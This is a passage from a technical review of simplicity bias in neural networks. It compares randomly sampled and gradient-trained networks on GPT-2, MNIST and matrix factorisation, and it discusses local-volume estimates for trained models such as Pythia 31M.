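These experiments are good evidence that architecture determines much of the bias, but the functions are tiny compared with those that image or language models compute. The number of grid points grows as 64^d for d inputs, so the group used the wave and polynomial measures only on functions with two inputs.

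### Text from untrained GPT-2

Goldblum and colleagues first had GPT-2 models with random weights generate sequences of ten tokens, using only two tokens from the vocabulary as 0 and 1. They drew new weights for each sequence. There are only 1,024 such sequences, so a million draws gave good estimates of how often each one appears. They repeated this with three sizes of GPT-2.

They defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest unit that produces it by repetition. Ten 0s have a complexity of 1, and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. This measure is easy to calculate but captures only exact repetition. For instance, 0000000001 gets the maximum score of 10, although it can be described briefly as nine 0s followed by a 1.

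Untrained models assigned exponentially higher probability to low-complexity sequences than to complex ones, and this bias was stronger in trained models. The untrained models also predicted the next token of a low-complexity sequence better than chance, although the average accuracy over all 1,024 sequences must be exactly 50%.

A preference for one token could account for part of this. If each random network favoured one of the two tokens by 70% to 30% and ignored the context, ten 0s would come up about 14 times as often as with fair coin flips. The same problem arises with near-constant truth tables and image labels.

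For longer text, the group generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each model and 100,000 from fair coin flips. The null hypothesis was that GPT-2's sequences are, on average, at least as complex as the coin flips. A one-sided t-test rejected it for every model, with p-values that round to zero. The average complexities were:

| Source | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
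| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Fair coin flips | 98.36 | – |

The p-values show that the difference is real, but for untrained models it is only 0.36 out of 98.36, about 1% of the difference that training makes in the Base model. With 100,000 sequences on each side, a t-test can detect differences far too small to matter.

The coin flips average 98.36 instead of 100 because the start of a sequence often matches its end by chance. If the first and last tokens are the same, for example, repeating the first 99 tokens produces the whole sequence. A mild preference for one token would make such matches more common and could explain the untrained models' slightly lower scores.

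The test statistics also show that long runs of pure repetition were rare. A sequence that repeats one token 100 times scores 1. If even one untrained sequence in a thousand had been like that, the scores would have varied too much to give the reported t-statistics of around −40. Goldblum and colleagues write that untrained GPT models repeat themselves, as trained ones are known to do. Their short sequences support that, but the 100-token results suggest the effect is very weak in longer sequences.

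The same paper also tests GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The group built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had already trained on a huge amount of text, so this result can't show what its prior was before training.

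Teney and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate 100 tokens from each of 1,000 untrained GPT-2 models with random weights, starting from one random token, and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting sequences. The standard design produced relatively simple sequences. Replacing its GELU units with ReLUs made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine units made them more complex. Increasing the scaling factor in layer normalisation also raised complexity, and extra depth increased the differences between designs.

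The pattern largely matches the one in fully connected networks, which suggests that transformers get the bias from the same components. SELU is an exception, since it kept complexity low in the small networks but not in the transformers. The researchers couldn't explain some of the bends in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine units.

Greedy text is also an indirect measure of the function. An untrained language model typically spreads its probability thinly over tens of thousands of tokens, so a tiny change in the context can change which token is most likely. Its greedy text could therefore vary a lot even if its next-token probabilities were almost the same in every context. A more complex sequence doesn't necessarily mean a much more complex underlying function.

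### How far GPT-2 is from current models

GPT-2 Large has about 770 million weights, less than half a percent as many as the largest GPT-3 model. Some open-weight models now have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and current models often accept hundreds of times as many tokens as GPT-2.

The number of weights may be a smaller problem than the longer contexts. The three sizes of untrained GPT-2 had almost identical average complexities, and extra width either had no effect or lowered sensitivity in the other experiments. The effect of longer contexts is harder to assess, because Bhattamishra and colleagues only tested inputs up to 200 bits and the theorem by Kövér and colleagues takes effect at an unspecified length.

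Transformer design has also changed, and many recent language models use gated activation functions and a simpler form of layer normalisation. Some also send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In the small networks that Teney and colleagues tested, gating raised complexity, while normalisation and residual connections kept it down. How these effects combine in a recent design would have to be tested, and none of the four studies tested a random transformer with all these changes.

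None of them measured how an untrained language model's next-token probabilities vary across a wide range of contexts, either. Doing so would need no training, only replacing single tokens in those contexts and recording how much the probabilities change. Bhattamishra and colleagues already used a similar word-replacement test on trained sentiment classifiers.

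## Random sampling compared with gradient training on real datasets

One can test the prior's role in generalisation without listing functions or choosing a complexity measure. The method is to draw networks at random, keep those that label every training example correctly, and test them on new examples. If the prior is the main reason trained networks generalise, these random networks should do about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. If they do much worse, training must add a bias beyond the prior.

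This test examines the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. SGD would then usually reach a good setting simply because bad ones are rare.

Random sampling tests simplicity bias only indirectly, because how well a network generalises depends on the true labels of unseen data, and the prior is defined without labels. If random networks generalise well, their prior suits the task, but it need not favour short descriptions, just as a Gaussian kernel can suit a task without favouring them. Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias.

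### What guess-and-check guarantees

Let p be the probability that a random network computes exactly the right function. That function always fits the training data, so guess-and-check takes at most about 1/p draws on average. It can stop earlier at a wrong function that also fits. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) works out how likely that is.

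A function that mislabels a share ε of all inputs gets m random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Over about 1/p draws, the expected number of such functions that fit is therefore at most e^(−εm)/p. This falls below 1 once

m > ln(1/p) / ε

The error is therefore unlikely to be much larger than ln(1/p)/m. The full theorem adds a small term for the chance that the guarantee fails. If p is 10^−20, about 570 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, but the computing time grows with 1/p itself. If the right function were a billion times rarer, the search would need only about 210 more examples but could take 10^29 draws instead of 10^20.

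According to Pakman and colleagues, Berchenko's *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same account and calls guess-and-check a "naive algorithm". If simplicity bias gives a function of complexity K a probability p of about 2^−K, then ln(1/p) in the formula is about 0.7K, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the target's complexity.

This is only useful if p isn't extremely small, and Buzaglo and colleagues give a reason it might not be. They assume that a small "teacher" network computes the right labels. A much larger "student" network can compute exactly the same function with a few of its hidden units, as long as the rest don't affect the output. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit has no effect if the single weight leading out of it is zero, and the weights leading into it can then take any value.

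Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and every weight takes one of 256 values, including zero. The student has 101,000 weights, not counting biases, but only 1,500 need particular values. These are the 500 that copy the teacher's first layer and the output weight of each of the student's 1,000 hidden units. So ln(1/p) is at most 1,500 × ln 256, or about 8,300, and a 10% error needs roughly 83,000 examples. A bound based on all 101,000 weights would require 5.6 million examples.

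The argument depends on weights being exactly zero fairly often, which never happens with continuous weights. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removed this restriction for deep ReLU networks with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. It gives the unused units strongly negative bias terms, so their ReLUs output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value in the range. The weights that reproduce the teacher only need to stay within a narrow interval around the teacher's values, so the set of suitable settings has nonzero volume.

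In a layer of 1,000 units that imitates a teacher with 5, this restricts only about 6,000 of the million or so weights and constants. For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, the error is at most about

w · d · W · D / m

up to constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 100,000, compared with about 9 million weights between the hidden layers. The guarantee still gets weaker in proportion to both the width and the depth of the larger network.

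Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong training labels. A random network that fits those labels can still be right on most other inputs, because a small addition to the teacher can memorise the wrong labels as narrow spikes. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound is at least about that share times the network's width, W. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound becomes useless once one label in a thousand is wrong.

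These theorems explain how random networks could generalise. They count a function as simple if a small network can compute it, so simplicity depends on the architecture. They don't show that a small enough teacher network can produce real image labels. They also don't show whether SGD would do better, because they only bound the error of random networks.

### SGD and the posterior on the same test images

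In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared trained and random networks by the individual functions they produced as well as by average accuracy. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same training set, each from a new random start, and counted how often each labelling of a small test set appeared. They then estimated how often random networks that fit the same training data would produce each labelling.

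Their main example was a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits. It was trained on 10,000 images and tested on 100, so 2^100 functions fit the training data. They also tested convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM that classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and a fully connected network on radar readings of the ionosphere.

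Guess-and-check is impossible with 10,000 training images, so the group used the Gaussian-process limit for the random-sampling side of the comparison. When training used a squared-error loss, they could sample directly from the Gaussian-process posterior. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed expectation propagation, the approximation already used for image labels, and the match between random sampling and gradient training was somewhat looser.

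On MNIST with squared error, the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random networks. The same few tens of functions, or labellings, made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For most of the common functions, the two probabilities were within a factor of ten of each other.

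Results on the other datasets were similar but less precise. The LSTM had an average error of 4.28% on 50 test reviews after training on 45,000, and the functions it learned most often also had a high probability under the Gaussian process. On the ionosphere data, the errors were 4.59% for Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and 5.41% for the Gaussian process.

This is the best evidence that the posterior resembles what SGD finds on real data, although the tasks were easy. A network with 2% error gets about two of the 100 test images wrong. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were roughly independent. If two accurate methods tend to misclassify the same few digits, they will often produce the same labellings, even if they would behave differently on unusual inputs.

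The agreement got worse when 20% of the MNIST training labels were randomised. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and the functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. The group's explanation is that the posterior is less biased, so no small set of functions dominates and details of training have more influence. The agreement may also be weaker on harder datasets. CIFAR-10 is not among the four tested, and the estimated prior gave its true labels much less of an advantage over coin flips than it gave MNIST's.

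Training settings also affected error on clean data. With Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such changes second-order because their main question is why networks generalise at all.

### Sixteen handwritten digits

Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check directly on small tasks instead of using the Gaussian-process approximation. Their random networks generalised about as well as trained ones, and they concluded that SGD's bias is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the approach and reached the opposite conclusion.

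The study mainly used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. For one experiment, it collected 2,000 random networks and 2,000 SGD-trained networks that correctly labelled all 16 MNIST training images as 0 or 7. Coin flips would match 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion, which is why the study stopped at 32 training images and two classes.

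Chiang and colleagues started SGD with every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With this initialization, Peleg and Hein got similar average test accuracies, 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random networks. But these starting weights were much larger than usual and produced large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD stops making progress while some images are still close to the decision boundary.

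With Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size and is standard for ReLU networks, SGD reached 96.3%. The random networks' result didn't change, because rescaling the weights of this ReLU network doesn't change the labels it predicts.

Two groups of networks had the same prior over functions, the same training images and the same algorithm, but their test errors were 16.4% and 3.7%. The prior can't account for that difference. It still has a large effect here, since guess-and-check reached about 83% accuracy with only 16 examples, compared with 50% by chance. But well-initialised SGD made less than a quarter as many errors.

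Peleg and Hein attribute SGD's advantage to larger margins, meaning more distance between the images and the decision boundary. This may also help explain why the Gaussian process did so well in the MNIST comparison with squared error. The Gaussian process conditions on outputs close to −1 or 1 for the training images, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign, however close to zero. The amount of training data also differed by a factor of more than 600, so the margin is probably only part of the explanation.

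### Measuring volume with a random walk

In *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the volume hypothesis by exploring the space of weights using molecular dynamics, a method for simulating how atoms move. Pakman and colleagues report that, for many models with low training loss, the volume was largest at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully optimised SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

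These experiments used far more training data than guess-and-check can handle. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data might explain the conflict, and they looked for a method that would work with amounts in between.

They used networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1, so volume is just a count. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A network with 75,958 weights has 2^75,958 settings, far too many to check, and settings that fit all the training data are extremely rare. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy, estimates g with a random walk:

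1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here between 3 and 9, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the resulting accuracies by a factor that starts at about 2.72. This discourages the walk from staying there.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs of accuracies about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and start counting visits again.

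Suppose 1,000 times as many parameter settings give a test accuracy of 70% as give 72%, at the same training accuracy. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at 70%. Wang-Landau always accepts a proposed move from 70% to 72% but accepts the reverse move only once in 1,000 times, so it visits both about equally. The correction needed to equalise the visits gives the ratio of the volumes. The estimates stabilise as the factor shrinks towards 1.

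The group ran four or six walks in parallel, each on its own graphics processor, and swapped networks between them where their accuracy ranges overlapped. The walks covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a window of about ten percentage points around the peak. With 300 or 600 training images, a run took between 11 and 27 days.

They tested three convolutional networks: a base model, a deeper one with an extra convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one with 151,862 weights. They used the full ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Among networks with no training errors, the volume peaked at a particular accuracy and dropped so quickly on either side that a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. They therefore took the accuracy at the peak as the result of random sampling.

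For the comparison, they trained the same binary networks with BinaryConnect, a method for training binary weights with gradients. They ran it on all the data at once (gradient descent, GD) and in small batches (SGD). Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent for random sampling, GD and SGD, in that order:

| Dataset and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
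| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

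Gradient training beat random sampling in every case, but its lead generally shrank as the number of images grew. Across both training methods and all six rows, the lead averaged 25 percentage points with 30 images, 12 with 300 and just under 10 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias from training dominates when data are scarce and that the bias from the architecture matters more as data increase. The peaks in volume also got narrower with more data, so random networks differed less from one another.

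The lead shrank in all twelve comparisons from 30 to 300 images, but grew in four of the twelve from 300 to 600. Some accuracies varied a lot between training runs. For the base model on MNIST with 300 images, SGD's accuracy was 78.3% ± 8.0. Small changes in the lead may therefore not mean much.

A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if one still makes far fewer errors. With 30 training images, the base model on MNIST made 1.7 times as many test errors under random sampling as under GD. The ratio was 2.0 with 300 images and 2.2 with 600, so GD's advantage grew by this measure. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio rose for all three models on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random sampling with 600 images was still less accurate than GD with 300 in all six rows.

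It is also hard to tell how good the trained networks could have been. Binary weights can't change gradually, so gradient methods need a workaround. SGD with small batches did worse than GD in most cases. Better training settings might have widened the gap, as they did for LeNet.

The explanation based on dataset size is plausible but not established, because the experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Yang and colleagues also differ in their networks and sampling methods. If the gap closes, it does so beyond 600 images. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

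### Opposite theorems for width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem where they could prove when random sampling works. The task is to recover a hidden matrix, a grid of numbers, from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries.

In their experiments, the hidden matrix was 5 by 5 and there were 15 measurements, which infinitely many matrices fit. But the hidden matrix had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of a single row. Nine numbers are enough to describe such a matrix, so 15 measurements are enough for a learner biased toward low rank to find it. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, much like a neural network without activation functions. The width is the size of the inner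 matrices and the depth is the number of matrices multiplied. The group also considered versions with activation functions between the matrices.

They proved that as the width grows, guess-and-check eventually does no better than ignoring the data. The theorem covers the linear case and antisymmetric activations such as tanh, which give the opposite output for the opposite input. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and as the width grows, the entries approach independent Gaussian numbers, so the measurements give no information about the parts of the matrix they didn't cover. For Gaussian weights and a fixed tolerance on the training error, the difference between guess-and-check and ignoring the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

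An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that gradient descent, started from very small weights, does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case with suitable measurements. Together with that theorem, the result from Alexander and colleagues gives what is, as far as they know, the first proven case where guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent.

Increasing depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product approaches rank one as more matrices are multiplied. In the linear case, with the product scaled to a fixed size, the chance that a random solution fits the measurements but generalises badly falls in inverse proportion to depth. The prior itself becomes biased towards solutions with the right structure. The theorem requires the hidden matrix to have rank one, which is the case that suits deep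 products best.

The group's experiments matched both theorems, and the pattern also appeared with Leaky ReLU, an activation the theory doesn't cover. Guess-and-check was too slow to test with ordinary ReLU. The theorems contain unspecified constants, so they don't give the width or depth a particular network needs for the effects to appear.

The width theorem does not rule out the volume hypothesis for all wide networks, since the Gaussian process on MNIST had infinite width and an error of only 1.61%. The inputs are probably the main reason that matrix factorisation and MNIST differ. In matrix factorisation, the columns of the matrix correspond to a network's outputs for inputs such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). These inputs share no nonzero entries, and an infinitely wide network with an antisymmetric activation gives unrelated outputs for them. Two images of the digit 7 share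 many bright pixels, so the network's outputs for them are correlated and the label of one helps predict the label of the other. Extra width therefore removes the useful bias in matrix factorisation but preserves much of it on MNIST.

The bounds from narrow teachers are also consistent with the width theorem. Buzaglo and colleagues use weights that are exactly zero with a fixed probability, so a wide network has a reasonable chance of behaving like a narrow one. With Gaussian weights, every unit contributes a little, and in a very wide layer these contributions average out.

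### Functions that gradients can't find

A thought experiment shows that SGD and random sampling can't agree on every function. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. A short program that has the key can compute them easily. A network whose weights encode the key can do the same calculation, so the function has some prior probability.

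Suppose a network with 10,000 8-bit weights can compute the function. A uniformly random draw of those weights then computes it with probability at least 2^−80,000. By the guess-and-check bound, about 555,000 examples would be enough to learn it with 10% error. Random search could take around 10^24,000 draws, but the function it found would generalise.

Gradient descent would almost certainly fail to learn the function. A partly correct key gives outputs that are no better than chance, so small improvements to the weights don't reduce the error, and the gradient gives no useful direction. If gradient descent could learn the function from examples in a practical amount of time, it would have broken the cipher.

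Here, the posterior contains a solution that SGD can't reach, so random sampling would generalise better than training. Much of the debate concerns the opposite possibility, that SGD finds good solutions which random sampling misses. Both possibilities are consistent with the two methods agreeing closely on easy tasks, where the most likely functions are also easy to find by gradual improvement. Image classifiers are rarely trained on ciphers, but some ordinary tasks may contain parts that are simple to describe and hard to learn in small steps. None of these experiments measured how common such parts are.

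### Extrapolating along width, depth and data size

The studies disagree about what happens to random sampling as networks grow:

| Study | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | little effect | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | better in five of six cases | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues, theorems | falls to chance | approaches perfect |
| Madhow and Wang, upper bound on error | weaker guarantee | weaker guarantee |

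Chiang and colleagues also reported that width helped random networks. The effect of width therefore ranges from helpful to very harmful, depending on the inputs, the activation function and the weight distribution. A result from one narrow network doesn't show how random sampling would perform in a wide network of a different design.

In the LeNet experiments, making the networks wider improved those trained with SGD but hardly changed the randomly sampled ones. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. If the same holds for larger models, the prior could explain why they generalise at all, but not why wider ones generalise better.

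Adding depth made LeNet worse by similar amounts under both methods, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. But Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is always harmful, and it clearly isn't in matrix factorisation. The deepest matrix products in the experiments had ten layers, and the deeper binary network had just one more layer than the base model. Both are much shallower than the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks.

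The evidence on data size is more favourable to the prior. Results from the binary networks suggest that gradient training's lead shrinks with more data, at least in percentage points. Mingard and colleagues also found that SGD matched the Gaussian process much more closely as they increased the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. However, the comparisons on larger datasets relied on an infinite-width approximation. Exact guess-and-check was used on at most 32 images, while the full MNIST training set has 60,000.

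The test would need to change for language models. All these comparisons keep only networks that fit their training data exactly or almost exactly, but a language model can't predict every next token in its training text with certainty, because the same words can have different continuations. Buzaglo and colleagues show that their bound extends to a version of guess-and-check that stops once the training error is below a chosen threshold. Random and trained language models could similarly be compared at equal training loss, but drawing random weights until a model predicts text well is infeasible. A more practical option is to start from a trained network and estimate its local volume, which is the probability of drawing weights in the surrounding region where the network behaves almost the same.

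## Measurements on trained image and language models

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the local volume of two image networks and a small language model.

### Local volume

Moving a network's weights away from their trained values changes its outputs, quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Scherlis and Belrose measure the change from the trained network's outputs with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They average it over a sample of inputs and usually allow up to 0.01 nats (a unit of information), which is about the change from 50–50 to 57–43 in a prediction with two possible outcomes.

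The neighbourhood contains every weight setting reachable from the anchor along a straight line without exceeding the limit. Its local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the network's initial distribution fall inside it. This definition depends only on whether a network behaves like the anchor, not on whether its answers are correct.

Local volume also measures complexity, because a model's behaviour takes more bits to describe when its local volume is smaller. Suppose two people share the same endless list of random networks. One can describe the trained model's behaviour to the other by giving the position of the first network on the list that falls inside the neighbourhood. If the local volume is V, that position is around 1/V, and writing it down takes about log₂(1/V) bits.

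### Why the estimate comes out too small

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the KL divergence reaches the limit. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume of the region is

volume = c_n · average of r(u)^n

where c_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1. They average over 100 to 3,000 directions. For the local volume, they also weight each part of each line by the density of the initial distribution.

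The formula is exact, but nearly all of the average comes from rare directions in which the region extends unusually far. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. In many dimensions, a random direction mixes all the axes about equally, and the short axes keep r(u) close to 1.4 almost every time. The ellipsoid's true volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 7 per dimension, or 26 million orders of magnitude for 31 million weights. Taking more samples hardly helps, because the directions that would correct the average are almost never sampled.

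Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate can't be negative and is right on average, so the chance that it is too large by a factor of 10^m or more is at most one in 10^m. When two versions of the method give different results, the larger is almost certainly the better one.

Scherlis and Belrose use this fact to test a correction called preconditioning. They stretch the random directions towards those in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then divide by a factor that compensates for the uneven sampling. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and the stretch were ideal, every sample would give the exact volume. For large networks, they base the stretch on the Adam optimiser's records of how steep the loss has been along each weight.

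The correction clearly raised the estimates for all three networks. In the smallest, with 4,810 weights, a rough version that treats each weight separately worked much better than one based on the full matrix of curvatures, which barely improved on no correction. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it. They also say it is unclear how close even their best estimates are to the true values.

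### One in 10^(360 million)

The language model was Pythia 31M, a small research model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose put its local volume at about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Each factor of ten is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the description length is

3.6 × 10^8 × 3.32 ≈ 1.2 × 10^9 bits

This is roughly 39 bits per weight. Storing every weight as a 32-bit number takes only about 1.0 billion bits. If the estimate were right, picking out a network that behaves almost like Pythia would take more information than writing down Pythia's weights exactly.

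The figure is therefore too high as a measure of the model's complexity. Part of the excess probably comes from the estimator. In the ellipsoid example, the undershoot adds 2.8 bits per weight, and a wider spread of radii would add more.

The initial distribution may also contribute. Weights move during training, and the density of a Gaussian falls off quickly away from its centre. A weight that ends up five standard deviations out adds about 18 bits more to the figure than one at the centre, even if its exact value hardly matters. A high figure can therefore mean that the weights have moved a long way rather than that they need to be precise.

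Local volume also covers only one neighbourhood, whereas the prior P(f) includes all the weight settings that compute f. Reordering the units in a layer of 1,000 gives about 10^2,568 copies of the same network, but counting them all would barely change an exponent of 360 million. Other weight settings could produce the same behaviour in unrelated ways, and nobody knows their total volume.

The sample of text may introduce an error in the opposite direction. Scherlis and Belrose compared outputs on 20 passages, with 10,926 tokens in all. A change to the weights that hardly affects these predictions could still alter the model's behaviour on other text, so the neighbourhood for text in general may be smaller. The choice of limit matters less, because the volume grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. A limit ten times looser would reduce the figure by only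 about 1.7 bits per weight.

Even an exact volume for Pythia would not show that it is simple, because nobody knows the volumes of the other functions that fit its training text equally well. Comparing networks of the same design is more informative.

### Overfit networks and training checkpoints

Scherlis and Belrose compared two copies of a 3.4-million-weight version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They trained both on CIFAR-10, but "poisoned" one by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images.

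At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared on new images and on clean training images, where the two networks perform about equally well. This fits the idea that a network that generalises badly has learned something more complex. Ordinary overfitting may not have the same effect, because the poisoned network also had to learn a set of wrong answers. Scherlis and Belrose didn't make this comparison for Pythia.

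The poisoned network had the larger volume until around step 30,000 of training, probably because the extra term was slowing its learning. A large volume can therefore mean either that a network has learned a simple rule or that it hasn't learned much yet.

Pythia's local volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then kept falling smoothly, so its description length grew, as one would expect of any model that starts with no information about its data. The result is a useful check on the measure, but it doesn't show whether training favours simple functions over complex ones that fit equally well.

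### More data, smaller volume, better accuracy

Larger volumes do not always go with better generalisation, so searching for the largest region would not reliably find the best network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) shows why. It compares the volumes around minima, the low points of the loss where training ends up, for networks trained on different amounts of data.

They defined volume as the size of the region where the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. This definition differs from the one used for Pythia and doesn't use the initial distribution. They measured the volume along 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the network's weights.

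A fully connected network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reached 97.7% test accuracy, compared with 67.5% for one trained on 60 images. Both networks fit those 60 images, but when Fan and colleagues measured the volume of each network's low-loss region using only the loss on those 60, the less accurate network's region was much larger. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a dataset of photographed house numbers.

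This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, that training is likely to find solutions that occupy large regions of parameter space. With 60 images, training finds a large region that generalises poorly, because the region around the accurate solution is too small for training to find. Adding images rules out the poor solution, and the region around the accurate one is then the largest left. A detailed rule for recognising digits is also more complex than a crude one, so the prior gives it a lower probability and it takes more data to make it the most probable.

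For the image tasks, the longest distance that a random perturbation could go before reaching the threshold followed a power law:

r_max ∝ D^α

Here D is the number of training images, and α was about −0.18 for the MNIST network. Multiplying the data by 1,000 shrinks the radius to about 28% of its former length. In a network with 100,000 weights, this reduces the volume by about 55,000 orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, α was −0.34 for a fully connected network and −0.23 for a more accurate convolutional one.

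Adding wrongly labelled images shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to have a noticeable effect. This difference between wrong and correct labels is better evidence of simplicity bias than the power law, since almost any new data restrict the weights.

The pattern did not hold on two artificial tasks: separating points on a spiral (the "swiss roll") and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With enough data, training sometimes found minima with smaller volumes than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small regions with a large combined volume, but measuring one region at a time can't test this possibility. They also note that the differences were about as large as the variation between random starts.

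Modular arithmetic also shows that a network can compute an algorithmically simple function and still occupy a small region. Networks trained on such tasks often "grok": they memorise the training examples and only much later start to get new ones right. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), test accuracy rose sharply while the volume steadily shrank. They cite other research in which the final network could be compressed more than the one that had memorised its examples, which suggests that the final network's function was simpler.

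### Does training forget its starting point?

Local volume describes the region where a network ends up, but not whether the initial bias helped bring it there. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the starting point still affects a network after training. The study varied the scale of the initial weights, σ_w, and checked whether this changed the trained network's accuracy.

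Their main experiments used a nine-layer residual network (ResNet-9) on CIFAR-10. They tried 25 weight scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten random starts for each combination. "Initialisation memory" is the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst weight scales. With a batch size of 128, it was:

| Training method | Memory (percentage points) |
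|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| Same, 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

With the first method, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks got more than 99.5% of the training images right. The standard recipe combines a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images. It reached 94.2%, the highest accuracy in the study.

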